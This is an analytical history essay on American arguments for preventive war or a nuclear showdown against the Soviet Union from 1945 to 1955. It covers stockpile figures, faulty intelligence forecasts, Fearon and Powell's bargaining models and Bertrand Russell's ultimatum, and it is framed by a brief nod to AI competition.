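# American preventive war thinking, 1945 to 1955, and what it suggests for a state losing an AI lead

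## What was the nuclear monopoly, and what counts as preventive war?

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Then and for about six years afterward, a number of American officers, officials and intellectuals argued that the United States should fight the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before Soviet nuclear forces could match American ones. President Harry Truman refused, and so did Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953. What the advocates wanted is usually called preventive war, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, though no enemy attack is imminent. A state that leads in artificial intelligence and expects its lead to erode could reason in much the same way.

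Most of the argument inside the government involved a few institutions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services acting as a body, approved the war plans and advised the president. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which the Army Air Forces set up in March 1946, was the bomber force that would have carried atomic bombs to their targets. The National Security Council (NSC) was the president's committee for foreign and military policy. Its papers are known by their numbers, such as NSC-68, the April 1950 paper on rearmament.

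### Four years of monopoly and six of superiority

The monopoly began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, exploded its first device in the New Mexico desert (Vaynman and Williams 2005). It ended on 29 August 1949 with the first Soviet test. David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* dates the start of the Soviet crash programme to 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin signed a decree creating a special committee on the bomb. In 1946 the Soviet government set a target date for the bomb, which it missed by twenty months.

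After the first Soviet test, the United States had nuclear superiority, meaning that both sides had bombs but the Americans had many more and could deliver them better. The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November 1949, and for a third on 28 December.

The American numbers are official. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994) gives a total for every year up to 1961. The Soviet numbers are estimates and less reliable. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, note that Russia has released very little about the size of its stockpile, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) still relies on public information, historical records and occasional leaks. The yearly Soviet series here comes from *Global Nuclear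 Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by CNDP India, a disarmament coalition. Its Soviet figure for 1955 matches Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. But the table lists 235 American warheads in 1949, when the official count is 170, so its Soviet column is better for orders of magnitude than for exact comparison.

| Year | American warheads, Department of Energy | Soviet warheads, CNDP India |
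|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

For most of the monopoly, the United States had few atomic bombs and few aircraft that could deliver them. In *Atomic Cowboys*, Battle (2026) calls American atomic power before 1950 largely a "paper tiger". In 1947 the Strategic Air Command had twenty-two B-29 bombers able to carry an atomic bomb, but it had no bombs because the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held them all. The Commission kept the size of the stockpile so secret that the officers who drew up one 1947 war plan assumed there were at least 100 bombs. In June 1948 there were about fifty.

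This made the monopoly hard to exploit. When the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, the United States had few bombs; by the time it had more than a thousand, the Soviet Union had perhaps 120. The ratio between the two arsenals is a poor guide to what worried people, because 200 Soviet bombs could do far more harm to American cities than five, however many the Americans had. The ratio fell from about 60 to 1 in 1950 to about 10 to 1 in 1953, then rose slightly to 12 to 1 in 1955, even though the Soviet arsenal was still growing.

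The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one, made America's twelve-to-one advantage in weapons matter even less. According to Holloway, the United States demonstrated the basic design on 1 November 1952 with a 10-megaton explosion, several hundred times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and showed in November 1955 that it could also build the full weapon. The change is clearer in the American stockpile's explosive power than in its number of warheads. By official American figures, the total rose from about 50 megatons in 1952 to about 2,880 in 1955. After reading about the 1952 test, Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower in March 1954 that four or five of the newest bombs would kill several million people in London.

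### When Americans expected a Soviet bomb

Anyone arguing for acting before a rival catches up has to estimate when that will happen. American officials had many such estimates for the Soviet Union, and nearly all of them were later than the actual date.

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave three different ranges for when the Soviet Union would have a bomb within three months of 1945, and hedged each of them; in September he told the War Department ten years. His best-known estimate is the twenty years he gave Congress, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). The same post says that the Joint Chiefs expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s and that only the Air Force came close to the actual date. Groves doubted that Soviet industry could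 give Soviet scientists the support they would need, as an article in War on the Rocks explains, and Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb.

The intelligence agencies expected a Soviet bomb sooner than Groves did, but still later than it came. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the estimates that one office wrote for the CIA and its immediate predecessor. On 31 October 1946, with hardly any evidence, its analysts expected a bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they thought one doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. By July 1948 they had settled on a more precise but less accurate estimate than their first, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated both dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

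American analysts underestimated the Soviet atomic programme partly because they thought it was short of uranium. Britain and the United States had bought up the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. But in January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, a metal useful for extracting uranium from its ore. The United States produced three to five tons of it a year. The Bitterfeld shipments suggested production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the known Soviet reserves could supply. The analysts still trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly.

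They had also measured the Soviets against the American timetable, without allowing for Soviet advantages that the Manhattan Project had lacked: spies inside the American programme, technical information that the United States had published after the war, captured German specialists, and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, quotes the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, who said a few weeks after the test that he did not think "we were taken by surprise". His claim had slight merit, since the test came less than a year before the earliest date his analysts had thought possible. But it came nearly four years before the date they thought most likely, and Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, concludes that the Soviets needed half the time that American intelligence had predicted.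 An official who relied on the most probable date in July 1948 would have expected the monopoly to last another five years, but it lasted only fourteen months.

### Preventive war, preemptive attack and showdown

A preemptive attack is a first strike that a state makes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent or already under way. People often use the term interchangeably with preventive war, and the strategist Colin Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, thinks this has caused a great deal of needless confusion. Gray distinguishes the two by who has decided on war. In the preemptive case the enemy has, and the victim can only try to disrupt the attack or absorb it. A preventive war is a "war of discretion", in which the attacker could have left things as they were but strikes because it fears what the balance will look like later. Gray uses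 a separate term, precautionary war, for attacks on a state that merely might become a threat one day. That term doesn't fit the American advocates of 1945 to 1955, who knew that a Soviet bomb programme existed, or after 1949 that it had succeeded, and expected it to grow.

A preventive war is different from the preventive motive, which is a state's incentive to fight now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. Gray finds that motive in nearly every war in history, usually mixed with others. A state can also have a strong preventive motive without acting on it, as the United States did.

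In a showdown, a state issues an ultimatum or forces a crisis, using its current superiority to win concessions and accepting the risk of war. Many of the Americans who wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended preferred a showdown to an unannounced attack.

If the United States had bombed Soviet cities in 1948, with no Soviet offensive in preparation, it would have been a nearly pure case of preventive war. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs yet, and the only reason to strike would have been to keep it from getting them. If the Soviet army had been about to invade Western Europe, the same raid would have been preemptive, because the imminent attack doesn't have to be nuclear.

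If American intelligence in the mid-1950s had detected Soviet bombers fuelled and loaded on their runways, a strike on those airfields would have been preemptive. American planning later shifted toward this kind of first strike. The strike would have been preemptive because the Americans believed the bombers were about to leave, even though that belief might have been mistaken, since crews also fuel aircraft for exercises. Destroying the same bombers when no attack seemed imminent, because there would be twice as many of them in two years, would have started a preventive war.

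An ultimatum is harder to classify. If Washington had told Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy or be bombed, that would have been a showdown but not yet a war. It would have become a preventive war, preceded by a warning, only if Moscow refused and the Americans carried out the threat. A showdown is therefore a gamble that the other side will be frightened into giving way, and Soviet behaviour gave little reason to expect an easy win. Holloway describes how the Americans hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomacy more pliable at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. Stalin, afraid of seeming weak, took a harder line instead.

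A display of force is a showdown only if it demands that the other side give something up. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman sent B-29s to Europe. The planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, but he sent them to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if it had to. This was not a showdown, because the threat was meant to stop the Soviet Union from doing something.

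These distinctions may not hold when a government is frightened. The most direct challenge to them is in *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study that a University of Maryland scholar wrote for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office responsible for long-range comparisons of military strength. The study first describes two ways that analysts separate preemption from preventive war. One is timing, which Gray and most others use in their definitions. The other is who would want the war to start at that moment. By this second test, a war is preemptive when neither side wanted it but each may strike for fear that the other is about to, as can happen when weapons favour the attacker and the two sides are close to equal. It is preventive when only one side would gain from fighting now and the other would rather wait. By both tests, an American attack in 1948 would have been preventive.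 Timing is easier to apply to the historical record, since documents often show when a government expected to be attacked.

But the author doubts that either test explains why people care about the difference. The author thinks the reason is moral: people excuse preemption because war was coming anyway, and condemn preventive war because peace was still available. This distinction blurs when a leader believes war is inevitable. A cautious leader plans for the worst case, and may come to think that a rival left alone for ten years will use the following ten to strike. To such a leader, a rival's rearmament or pursuit of an atomic bomb can look like an attack already under way. The choice is then between winning a war now and losing one later, and it feels the same as the choice facing a commander who sees enemy bombers being readied. Scholars have also used the terms inconsistently. The author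 cites a 1956 book by Alfred Vagts that treats practically all such cases as preventive war, and a later book by Richard Tuck that calls the same cases preemption.

This is a persuasive description of how leaders talk themselves into war, but it does less damage to the definitions, because "inevitable" can describe two kinds of claim. A government can check, imperfectly, whether loaded bombers will take off within the hour by looking at what is happening. The claim that the Soviet Union would attack at some point in the 1950s was a forecast, and Gray, who wants to keep preventive war as an occasional option, concedes that the guesswork grows as the danger gets more distant. Much of the American government did not share that forecast. Battle reports that NSC 20/4, a policy paper of November 1948, described world domination as the Soviet Union's ultimate goal, yet held that the Soviets were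 not seeking a war and that one would most likely come from miscalculation. Steury cites a CIA historian's finding that the agency's most consistent message in these years was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Anyone who called war with the Soviet Union inevitable in 1948 was claiming to answer a much harder question than when the Soviets would have a bomb, and the CIA got that narrower, more technical question wrong by almost four years.

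## Why might a state that is ahead choose to fight now?

A state that is ahead can have a reason to start a war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. It may fear that once its rival catches up, resisting the rival's demands will be too dangerous and it will lose one dispute after another, even if peace holds. Political scientists have worked out, from only a few assumptions, when that fear could make war a rational choice.

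The preventive motive comes from relative decline, so a state can feel it even while its own forces are growing, as American nuclear forces were from 1945 to 1955. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy expects the motive to increase with the speed of the decline, how far behind the state expects to end up, how likely a later war seems, and the chance of winning now with acceptable losses. The motive also depends on how much risk the state's leaders will accept, how much influence the military has, and how secure the leaders are at home.

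A leading state can have a preventive motive even if it does not expect its rival to overtake it. Levy's later essay *Preventive War* argues that a limited gain can be enough if it carries the rival across an important threshold, and gives nuclear weapons as the clearest example. But even a government with a strong preventive motive can arm, look for allies or try to revive its economy instead of fighting. Levy doubts that great powers like to rely on allies for long, since alliances shift and do not remove the source of the threat. Levy also cannot name a war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

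### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

War harms both sides, so the rival ought to be able to offer the leading state a deal it prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so any split between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight would. Likewise, if war would harm two states, some division of whatever they are disputing will suit both better than war, and anyone explaining a war between rational governments has to show what kept them from agreeing on it.

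One possible reason is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve and an incentive to exaggerate both, so neither can trust what the other says. But some wars begin after much of this uncertainty has cleared. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, because he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

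Even when both sides know all the facts, they may face a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Suppose the rival, while still weak, offers generous terms for the next twenty years, and the leading state accepts. Ten years later the rival is strong, and the leading state would do badly in a war. The rival now has good reason to ask for new terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones. Both governments can foresee this, so the leading state has little reason to rely on the offer, even if the rival is sincere when it makes it.

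Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Austria and Germany feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there in return for not being attacked while it grew stronger, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, and Fearon thinks it was not worth proposing.

A declining state may attack even if its rival is not especially aggressive. In Fearon's account, the two governments understand each other's aims perfectly and would both rather avoid the losses of war. The declining state attacks because it expects a worse bargain later, as it would with almost any government in the rival's position. Levy gives intentions more weight, arguing that a government is more likely to strike first the more it expects its rival to exploit its new strength, for example because of an old feud or an unsettled border.

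In principle, the two states could avoid a preventive war in two ways. The rival could limit or give away the sources of its new strength, and Fearon notes that it may want to, since this could save it from being attacked. Or the leading state could commit itself to fighting later rather than giving way, so that the rival would gain nothing by growing stronger. But that commitment is also hard to believe if a later war would be a disaster for the state that made it.

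### A model with two periods

A small model, a cut-down version of Fearon's, makes the trade-off easier to see. There are two periods, now and later, and whatever the states are disputing is worth 1 in each. If the leading state fights now and wins, it holds everything in both periods. If it loses, it holds nothing. Let p₁ be its chance of winning, c₁ what the war costs it, and d the weight it gives to the later period relative to the present. War now is then worth

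p₁(1 + d) − c₁.

If the leading state waits, the most it can get in the first period is everything the rival is able to concede, which is 1. For the later period the rival can make no believable promise beyond what the leading state will then be able to hold on to, which we can call v₂. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d·v₂.

When the first expression is larger than the second, nothing the rival can credibly offer will prevent a war.

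The three cases below all use d = 1, so both periods count equally, and c₁ = 0.35, a loss equal to about a third of what is at stake in one period. The numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Chance of winning now (p₁) | Share held later (v₂) | War now | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Strong now, exposed later | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.1 | Fight |
| (b) Strong now, stable deterrence later | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.5 | Wait |
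| (c) Weaker than it looks now, exposed later | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.1 | Wait |

In case (a), the leading state would probably win a war today but expects to hold very little later. This can happen even if it never becomes the weaker side. Suppose it would still have an even chance of winning a later war but would suffer ruinous damage of 0.4 in fighting it. Fighting later would then be worth only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and a rival that knew this could push its demands until the leading state had 0.1 left.

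Case (a) also illustrates the commitment problem. If the two states could sign a binding treaty that gave the leading state 0.75 in each period, it would get 1.5 in total, more than the 1.45 it expects from war. The rival would get 0.5, and it would also do better than by fighting. War gives it a one-in-ten chance of holding everything for two periods, which is worth at most 0.2 before subtracting its losses from fighting. But if nothing binds the rival to the treaty, it will hand over only 0.1 in the second period instead of 0.75. Even if the rival gave up everything in the first period, the leading state would get only 1.1 in total, so it would still be better off fighting.

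In case (b) the balance of forces shifts just as far, but the rival cannot credibly threaten a war that would ruin it too, so the leading state still keeps half of what is in dispute. Waiting can then be worth up to 1.5, slightly more than the 1.45 from war, but only if the rival concedes everything in the first period. To match the value of war, the leading state needs at least 0.95 in that period, compared with 0.75 in case (c), where war is a worse bet. The model can therefore show that a peaceful bargain is possible, but not that the rival will offer it.

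### Can we win now, and at what cost?

The decision depends on whether the leading state can win now, how much damage the war would do to it, and whether the rival will really use its strength against it. In case (a), if only one number changes, the leading state should wait when its chance of winning now is below 72.5 percent, when the damage from war would exceed 0.7, or when it expects to hold more than 0.45 later. Being somewhat stronger than the rival is not enough, because even a state that expects to lose everything later should fight in this example only if its chance of winning is above 67.5 percent.

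The case for war also depends on the rival not recovering. In the model, the victor keeps everything for good, but a war could destroy only some of the rival's factories and bases and leave it able to rebuild. Suppose the leading state wins in case (a) but is back to holding 0.1 in the later period. War is then worth 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.35 = 0.64, far less than the 1.1 from waiting. Levy makes the same point about limited strikes, whose benefit may be too brief to justify the risk if the rival can rebuild within a few years. Estimates of what bombing could achieve were therefore especially important in the American case.

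A very large advantage can also weaken the motive to fight, Levy suggests, because a weak but growing opponent is not yet an immediate threat. A war may therefore be easiest to fight before the government is frightened enough to consider it.

The losses from war are harder to express as a single number, and whether war looks worthwhile depends heavily on how one does so. In the two-period model, the leading state bears those losses once but keeps its winnings for as long as the future lasts, so a government that cares a great deal about the future will find war attractive. If the later period counts twice as much as the present (d = 2), perhaps because it lasts longer, war is the better choice in all three cases, including case (c), where the chance of winning is only 60 percent.

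Fearon's full model, which has infinitely many periods, has the same feature. Let r₁ be the rising state's chance of winning now, r₂ its chance from the next period on, c the declining state's cost of war, and d the weight on each period relative to the one before, now a number below 1. The declining state attacks when

d·r₂ − r₁ > c(1 − d)².

The left side is roughly the size of the shift in power. On the right side, if d is 0.9, the cost of the war is multiplied by 0.01 and almost disappears.

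Powell criticizes this feature in a related model of Fearon's and prefers to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of everything that comes afterward. Call that fraction f, and let s be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

s(1 − f) > f.

A war that destroys a fifth of what is at stake then makes sense only if the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys a third, the rise must exceed 50 points. If it destroys half, no shift in power is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. Which version is more realistic depends on the war. A government can refill its treasury in a few years, but a country that loses its largest cities needs much longer to rebuild them, so Powell's assumption seems better for that kind of war.

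Powell also shows that the speed of the shift matters. Bargaining breaks down when the change in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what is left after each side has received what it could get by fighting. The rival can make up for each step of a slow shift with an immediate concession, but a sudden shift would require it to promise more for later than anyone would believe. Levy adds that a government facing a rapid shift has less time to arm, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival.

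A state that starts a war may unite other countries against it. Levy also cites work by Scott Silverstone arguing that Britain and France held back from fighting Germany in 1936 partly because they feared that even a successful war would produce an unstable and illegitimate peace. Elected politicians may give the later period a low weight, since they would face the consequences of a war themselves but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. In case (a), a government that gives the later period less than about 56 percent of the weight of the present should wait. But a state in decline may be more willing to take risks, because it sees mostly losses ahead, and psychological research cited by Levy suggests that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

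### Will the rival's strength really be used against us?

If Fearon is right, a leading state deciding whether to fight now has to consider whether its rival could later coerce it, as well as whether the rival would attack. A rival that never attacks can still leave the leading state with a v₂ of 0.1 if it can frighten that state into one concession after another. Case (b) therefore holds only if deterrence works against pressure as well as invasion. The leading state must be able to refuse a demand and convince the rival that it will stand by the refusal.

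Powell describes a second route to war that requires no shift in power. Both states can deter each other, but only by spending heavily on their armed forces year after year, and one of them decides that trying to eliminate the threat would be cheaper. In case (b), waiting beats fighting by at most 0.05, so an extra arms bill of more than 0.05 would make fighting the better choice. Powell's example is Eisenhower, who raised this worry in 1953.

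So two governments could agree on the military balance and how fast it was changing, and still disagree about whether to fight, if one expected a nuclear-armed rival to dictate terms and the other expected a stalemate. In the model, (a) and (b) differ only in that expectation.

### What if nobody knows how far the rival has got?

In practice, the leading state has to guess whether and when the rival's programme will succeed, although the cases so far have assumed that it knows. Suppose that in case (a) the leading state will hold 0.1 later if the programme succeeds and 0.9 if it fails. It should fight only if it thinks success is more than about 56 percent likely. If its losses from the war would be 0.5 instead of 0.35, that threshold rises to 75 percent.

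The arithmetic does not require certainty, which gives some support to Gray's argument that intelligence for a preventive war only has to be "good enough", because a government that insists on perfect knowledge will never act. But the evidence needed depends on the losses the war would bring, and a government that might be starting a very destructive war needs much better evidence than Gray's phrase suggests.

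A government can also misjudge how much time it has. If it thinks it has five years, it may reasonably put off deciding whether to fight, and then find that its rival already has the weapon, as the Americans did in 1949. The opposite mistake could be worse, because a government that expects the rival's weapon too soon may start a war it had years to avoid.

Secrecy also changes what the rival does. If the leading state could see everything, it could threaten to attack as soon as the rival began to build, and a rival that believed the threat might decide not to start. Fearon's rising state would want to limit its own strength in this situation. If the rival can hide the work, it may be tempted to start anyway and try to finish before anyone finds out. The leading state knows this, so finding no evidence of a programme does not reassure it much. It could end up attacking a rival that had no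 programme, or whose programme was failing.

A state that starts a preventive war might never learn that the war was a mistake. The study for the Office of Net Assessment warns that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that the threat existed. Doubters will always be able to ask whether the war was necessary, and the government that started it may have no evidence to give them.

### Bismarck's objection

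Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia and then the German Empire until 1890, rejected preventive war partly because he did not believe anyone could make this kind of forecast. In a passage that Goodreads' *Bismarck Quotes* attributes to the second volume of his memoirs, he recalls the Luxemburg dispute of 1867 and later occasions when the question was whether to bring on a war before the adversary was better prepared, on the grounds that Germany would probably have to fight it anyway. He says he always opposed this because "one cannot see the cards of Providence far enough ahead" to anticipate history by one's own calculations. Levy also quotes him, without giving a source, as comparing preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

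The objection applies mainly to v₂. To estimate it, a government has to predict whether the rival's programme will work, what the rival will want once it is strong, who its allies will be and how well the leading state will have adapted by then. An error in any of these predictions can reverse the decision about whether to fight now, while a war causes losses from the first day.

Levy replies that waiting is also a gamble, because it relies on a guess about the future that may be wrong. In the model, ignorance about the future can favor either choice, depending on the cost of the war. Someone with no idea what the leading state would hold later might put v₂ at 0.5, which narrowly favors waiting if the war costs 0.35 but favors fighting if it costs less than 0.3. Bismarck's point about foresight is therefore strongest when the war would be costly. It is weaker against someone who believes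 the war would be quick and its cost low, though that belief is also a forecast.

But the limits of foresight were only part of Bismarck's case against preventive war. In the same passage he says that even victorious wars cannot be justified unless they are forced on a country, which would rule out a preventive war even if the forecast were good. He also didn't think that an unknowable future was a reason to do nothing. In *We Germans Fear God and Nothing Else in the World!*, a speech to the German parliament in February 1888, he said that complications and coalitions "which no one can foresee" were always possible, and concluded that Germany had to be strong enough to meet them. In terms of the model, he wanted to raise v₂ by arming, without having to know who the enemy would be.

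## Who argued for striking or threatening the Soviet Union before it had the bomb?

Bertrand Russell, the best known of those who wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended, called for an ultimatum. A board of officers and civilian experts wanted a law requiring the president to strike first in some circumstances. Few advocates are on record as calling for an unannounced attack. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that preventive war had been a live issue before 1950 among "a very small but earnest minority of American citizens" (quoted in Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

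### The Baruch Plan

The United States first tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by agreement. In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee of five to study international control of atomic energy. Its report, the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority to exercise that control. In June the financier Bernard Baruch, Truman's delegate, presented a stricter version to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to bombs and would inspect for violations. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and would not give up its veto.

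The plan was meant to avoid the commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have no bombs, so it would not have to promise to use them with restraint. The plan was also somewhat urgent. The Joint Chiefs wrote in 1946, in a paper the State Department later published, that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time", and that the United States should therefore act before other nations had atomic weapons.

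But an agreement would still have depended on force. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) estimated that the United States would keep its bombs for about five years after an agreement. After that, any country that illegally seized the atomic plants on its territory could have a significant number of bombs in about a year. The department therefore wanted to keep American knowledge and factories indefinitely, and wanted the safeguards to include sanctions against a violator, "including war". The Soviet Union also faced a commitment problem, since it would have had to let inspectors in years before the Americans gave up their bombs.

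So the War Department was already prepared to fight a country that joined the system and then cheated. Some people outside the government wanted to threaten a country that refused to join, while others thought quieter pressure would be enough. James Conant, the president of Harvard, told a meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations that the Russians were more likely to agree "if we keep our strength and continue to produce atomic bombs", according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016).

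### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had opposed the First World War and supported the Second. He believed a few wars were justified, and in 1945 he thought a war to establish a world government might be one of them. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, sets out his conditions. The target country must have refused to join the world government and be impossible to persuade peacefully, and the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion. The world government must be democratic, and the purpose must be to make later wars less likely. A country that joined would lose the right to arm and make war, but could keep its own form of government, including socialism.

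Between 1945 and 1948, Russell made more than a dozen public statements about Russia and war. The table lists the most important ones, along with one private letter and an article from 1949.

| Date | Where | What Russell proposed | Would Moscow give way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade* | A confederation of states, and war if the Soviet Union would not join after time to consider | Perhaps, after hesitating |
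| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | An alliance that tells Russia to join on its terms or face war | He was inclined to think so |
| March 1948 | Article in *The New Leader* | The same kind of threat | He gave no opinion |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille, a Californian psychiatrist | The threat, and a war to "wipe out" communism | Not without war |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School, London | A Western alliance strong enough to show the Russians that they could not win | He hoped so |
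| September 1949 | Article in *The New Leader* | Using the West's temporary advantage to insist on world government, even to the point of war | Yes, if the West was obviously stronger |

The last article appeared on 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test but before the West knew the monopoly was over.

Russell feared what would happen to Europe. The news agency N.Z.P.A. reported him saying in Amsterdam in October 1947 that if war came after Russia had a store of atomic bombs, Russian troops would occupy the western part of the Continent and American troops would occupy Britain. The Americans would then bomb the Continent, he said, and the Russians would bomb Britain. He also drew on the 1930s, when he had supported the appeasement of Hitler. He had come to think this a mistake, and now expected Stalin to answer each concession with a larger demand.

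Russell also thought that a world war was probably coming anyway. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, analyses an April 1948 article in which Russell ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a stable division of the world into two blocs, an early war that America won, a Russian victory, and a draw, which he put last because it would lead to another war. But he thought the stable division unlikely. To someone with that forecast, an ultimatum is worth sending even if it will probably fail, because failure only brings forward a war that would be worse later.

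This helps to explain the letter to Marseille, which Russell wrote a month later, when he had stopped expecting the Soviets to yield. He told Marseille that war would be worthwhile even if Western Europe were "lost to civilization for centuries", but added that it would be an "immeasurable boon" if waiting allowed the West to defend its existing lines in Germany and Italy. Blitz attributes the letter's tone partly to the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but Perkins dates the start of the Berlin crisis to the last week of June, after Russell had written the letter. The communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February and the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan are better explanations.

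### Did Russell advocate preventive war?

Perkins says that Russell did argue for preventive war, in a conditional form. Perkins thinks the important question is what Russell expected to happen. Until the end of 1947 Russell said publicly that the Soviets would probably agree, so he was not recommending something he thought would lead to war. Perkins finds only one statement, the letter to Marseille, in which Russell both endorsed the threat and expected it to fail.

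Blitz denies that this was preventive war, because Russell's aim was to avoid a war by threatening one. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, rather than a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. Blitz also thinks that Russell's estimate of the odds is not decisive. Perkins replied in *Russell and Preventive War* that he and Blitz essentially agreed, and that the label did not matter as long as readers understood what Russell had proposed. The philosopher Douglas Lackey had argued that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty is hardly different from an unconditional call for war, and in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* he still held that Russell had called for preventive war.

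The demand was very large, but a government could have accepted it and survived, so Lackey's objection doesn't hold. Russell's proposal is best called a showdown. It was still closer to preventive war than Blitz suggests, because the threat committed the West to starting one if Moscow refused. Russell knew this, and told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

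Much therefore depended on whether Stalin would give way, and Russell had little evidence that he would. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could put the Soviet government in a position where it could not yield, even when yielding made sense. Russell never answered this warning, which Blitz considers a weakness. At the London meeting in September 1945, the bomb had made Stalin more stubborn. At the American atomic tests in the Pacific in 1946, according to the National Security Archive, a Soviet observer told an American scientist that the purpose was "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were not afraid. The scientist suspected a bluff, but a government about to submit would not bluff in this way.

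People who heard Russell often forgot his conditions. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, was a pupil at Westminster School in 1948 and recalled decades afterward that Russell had called for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. In the printed version of his talk, Russell recommends a stronger Western alliance. When someone then asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he compared three possibilities "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before Russia had the bomb, war afterward, and submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Lawson misremembered the recommendation, but a listener could easily have mistaken that answer for a call to attack.

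Russell described his own views inconsistently. A week after the talk he correctly denied having urged immediate war. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped to get the Baruch Plan accepted by threats. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". But when the BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true". He then explained that he had forgotten, and later claimed that he had made the threat only in private, although his December 1947 speech was public. Perkins suspects that he wanted to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille, while Blitz thinks that years of accusations had worn him down. Non-communists accused him too. Bone, in *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*, records that the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, voted 28 to 8 in November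 1950 to condemn his statements on the desirability of a preventive war.

### Churchill and von Neumann

Other famous people are often listed with Russell on much weaker evidence. The 2008 study for the Office of Net Assessment names Winston Churchill, along with Russell, among those who reasoned that the West should have fought a preventive war against Stalin during the American atomic monopoly, just as it should have fought one against Hitler. The study does not establish that Churchill asked any American to send an ultimatum or start a war. It also credits Kennan with the reply that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler.

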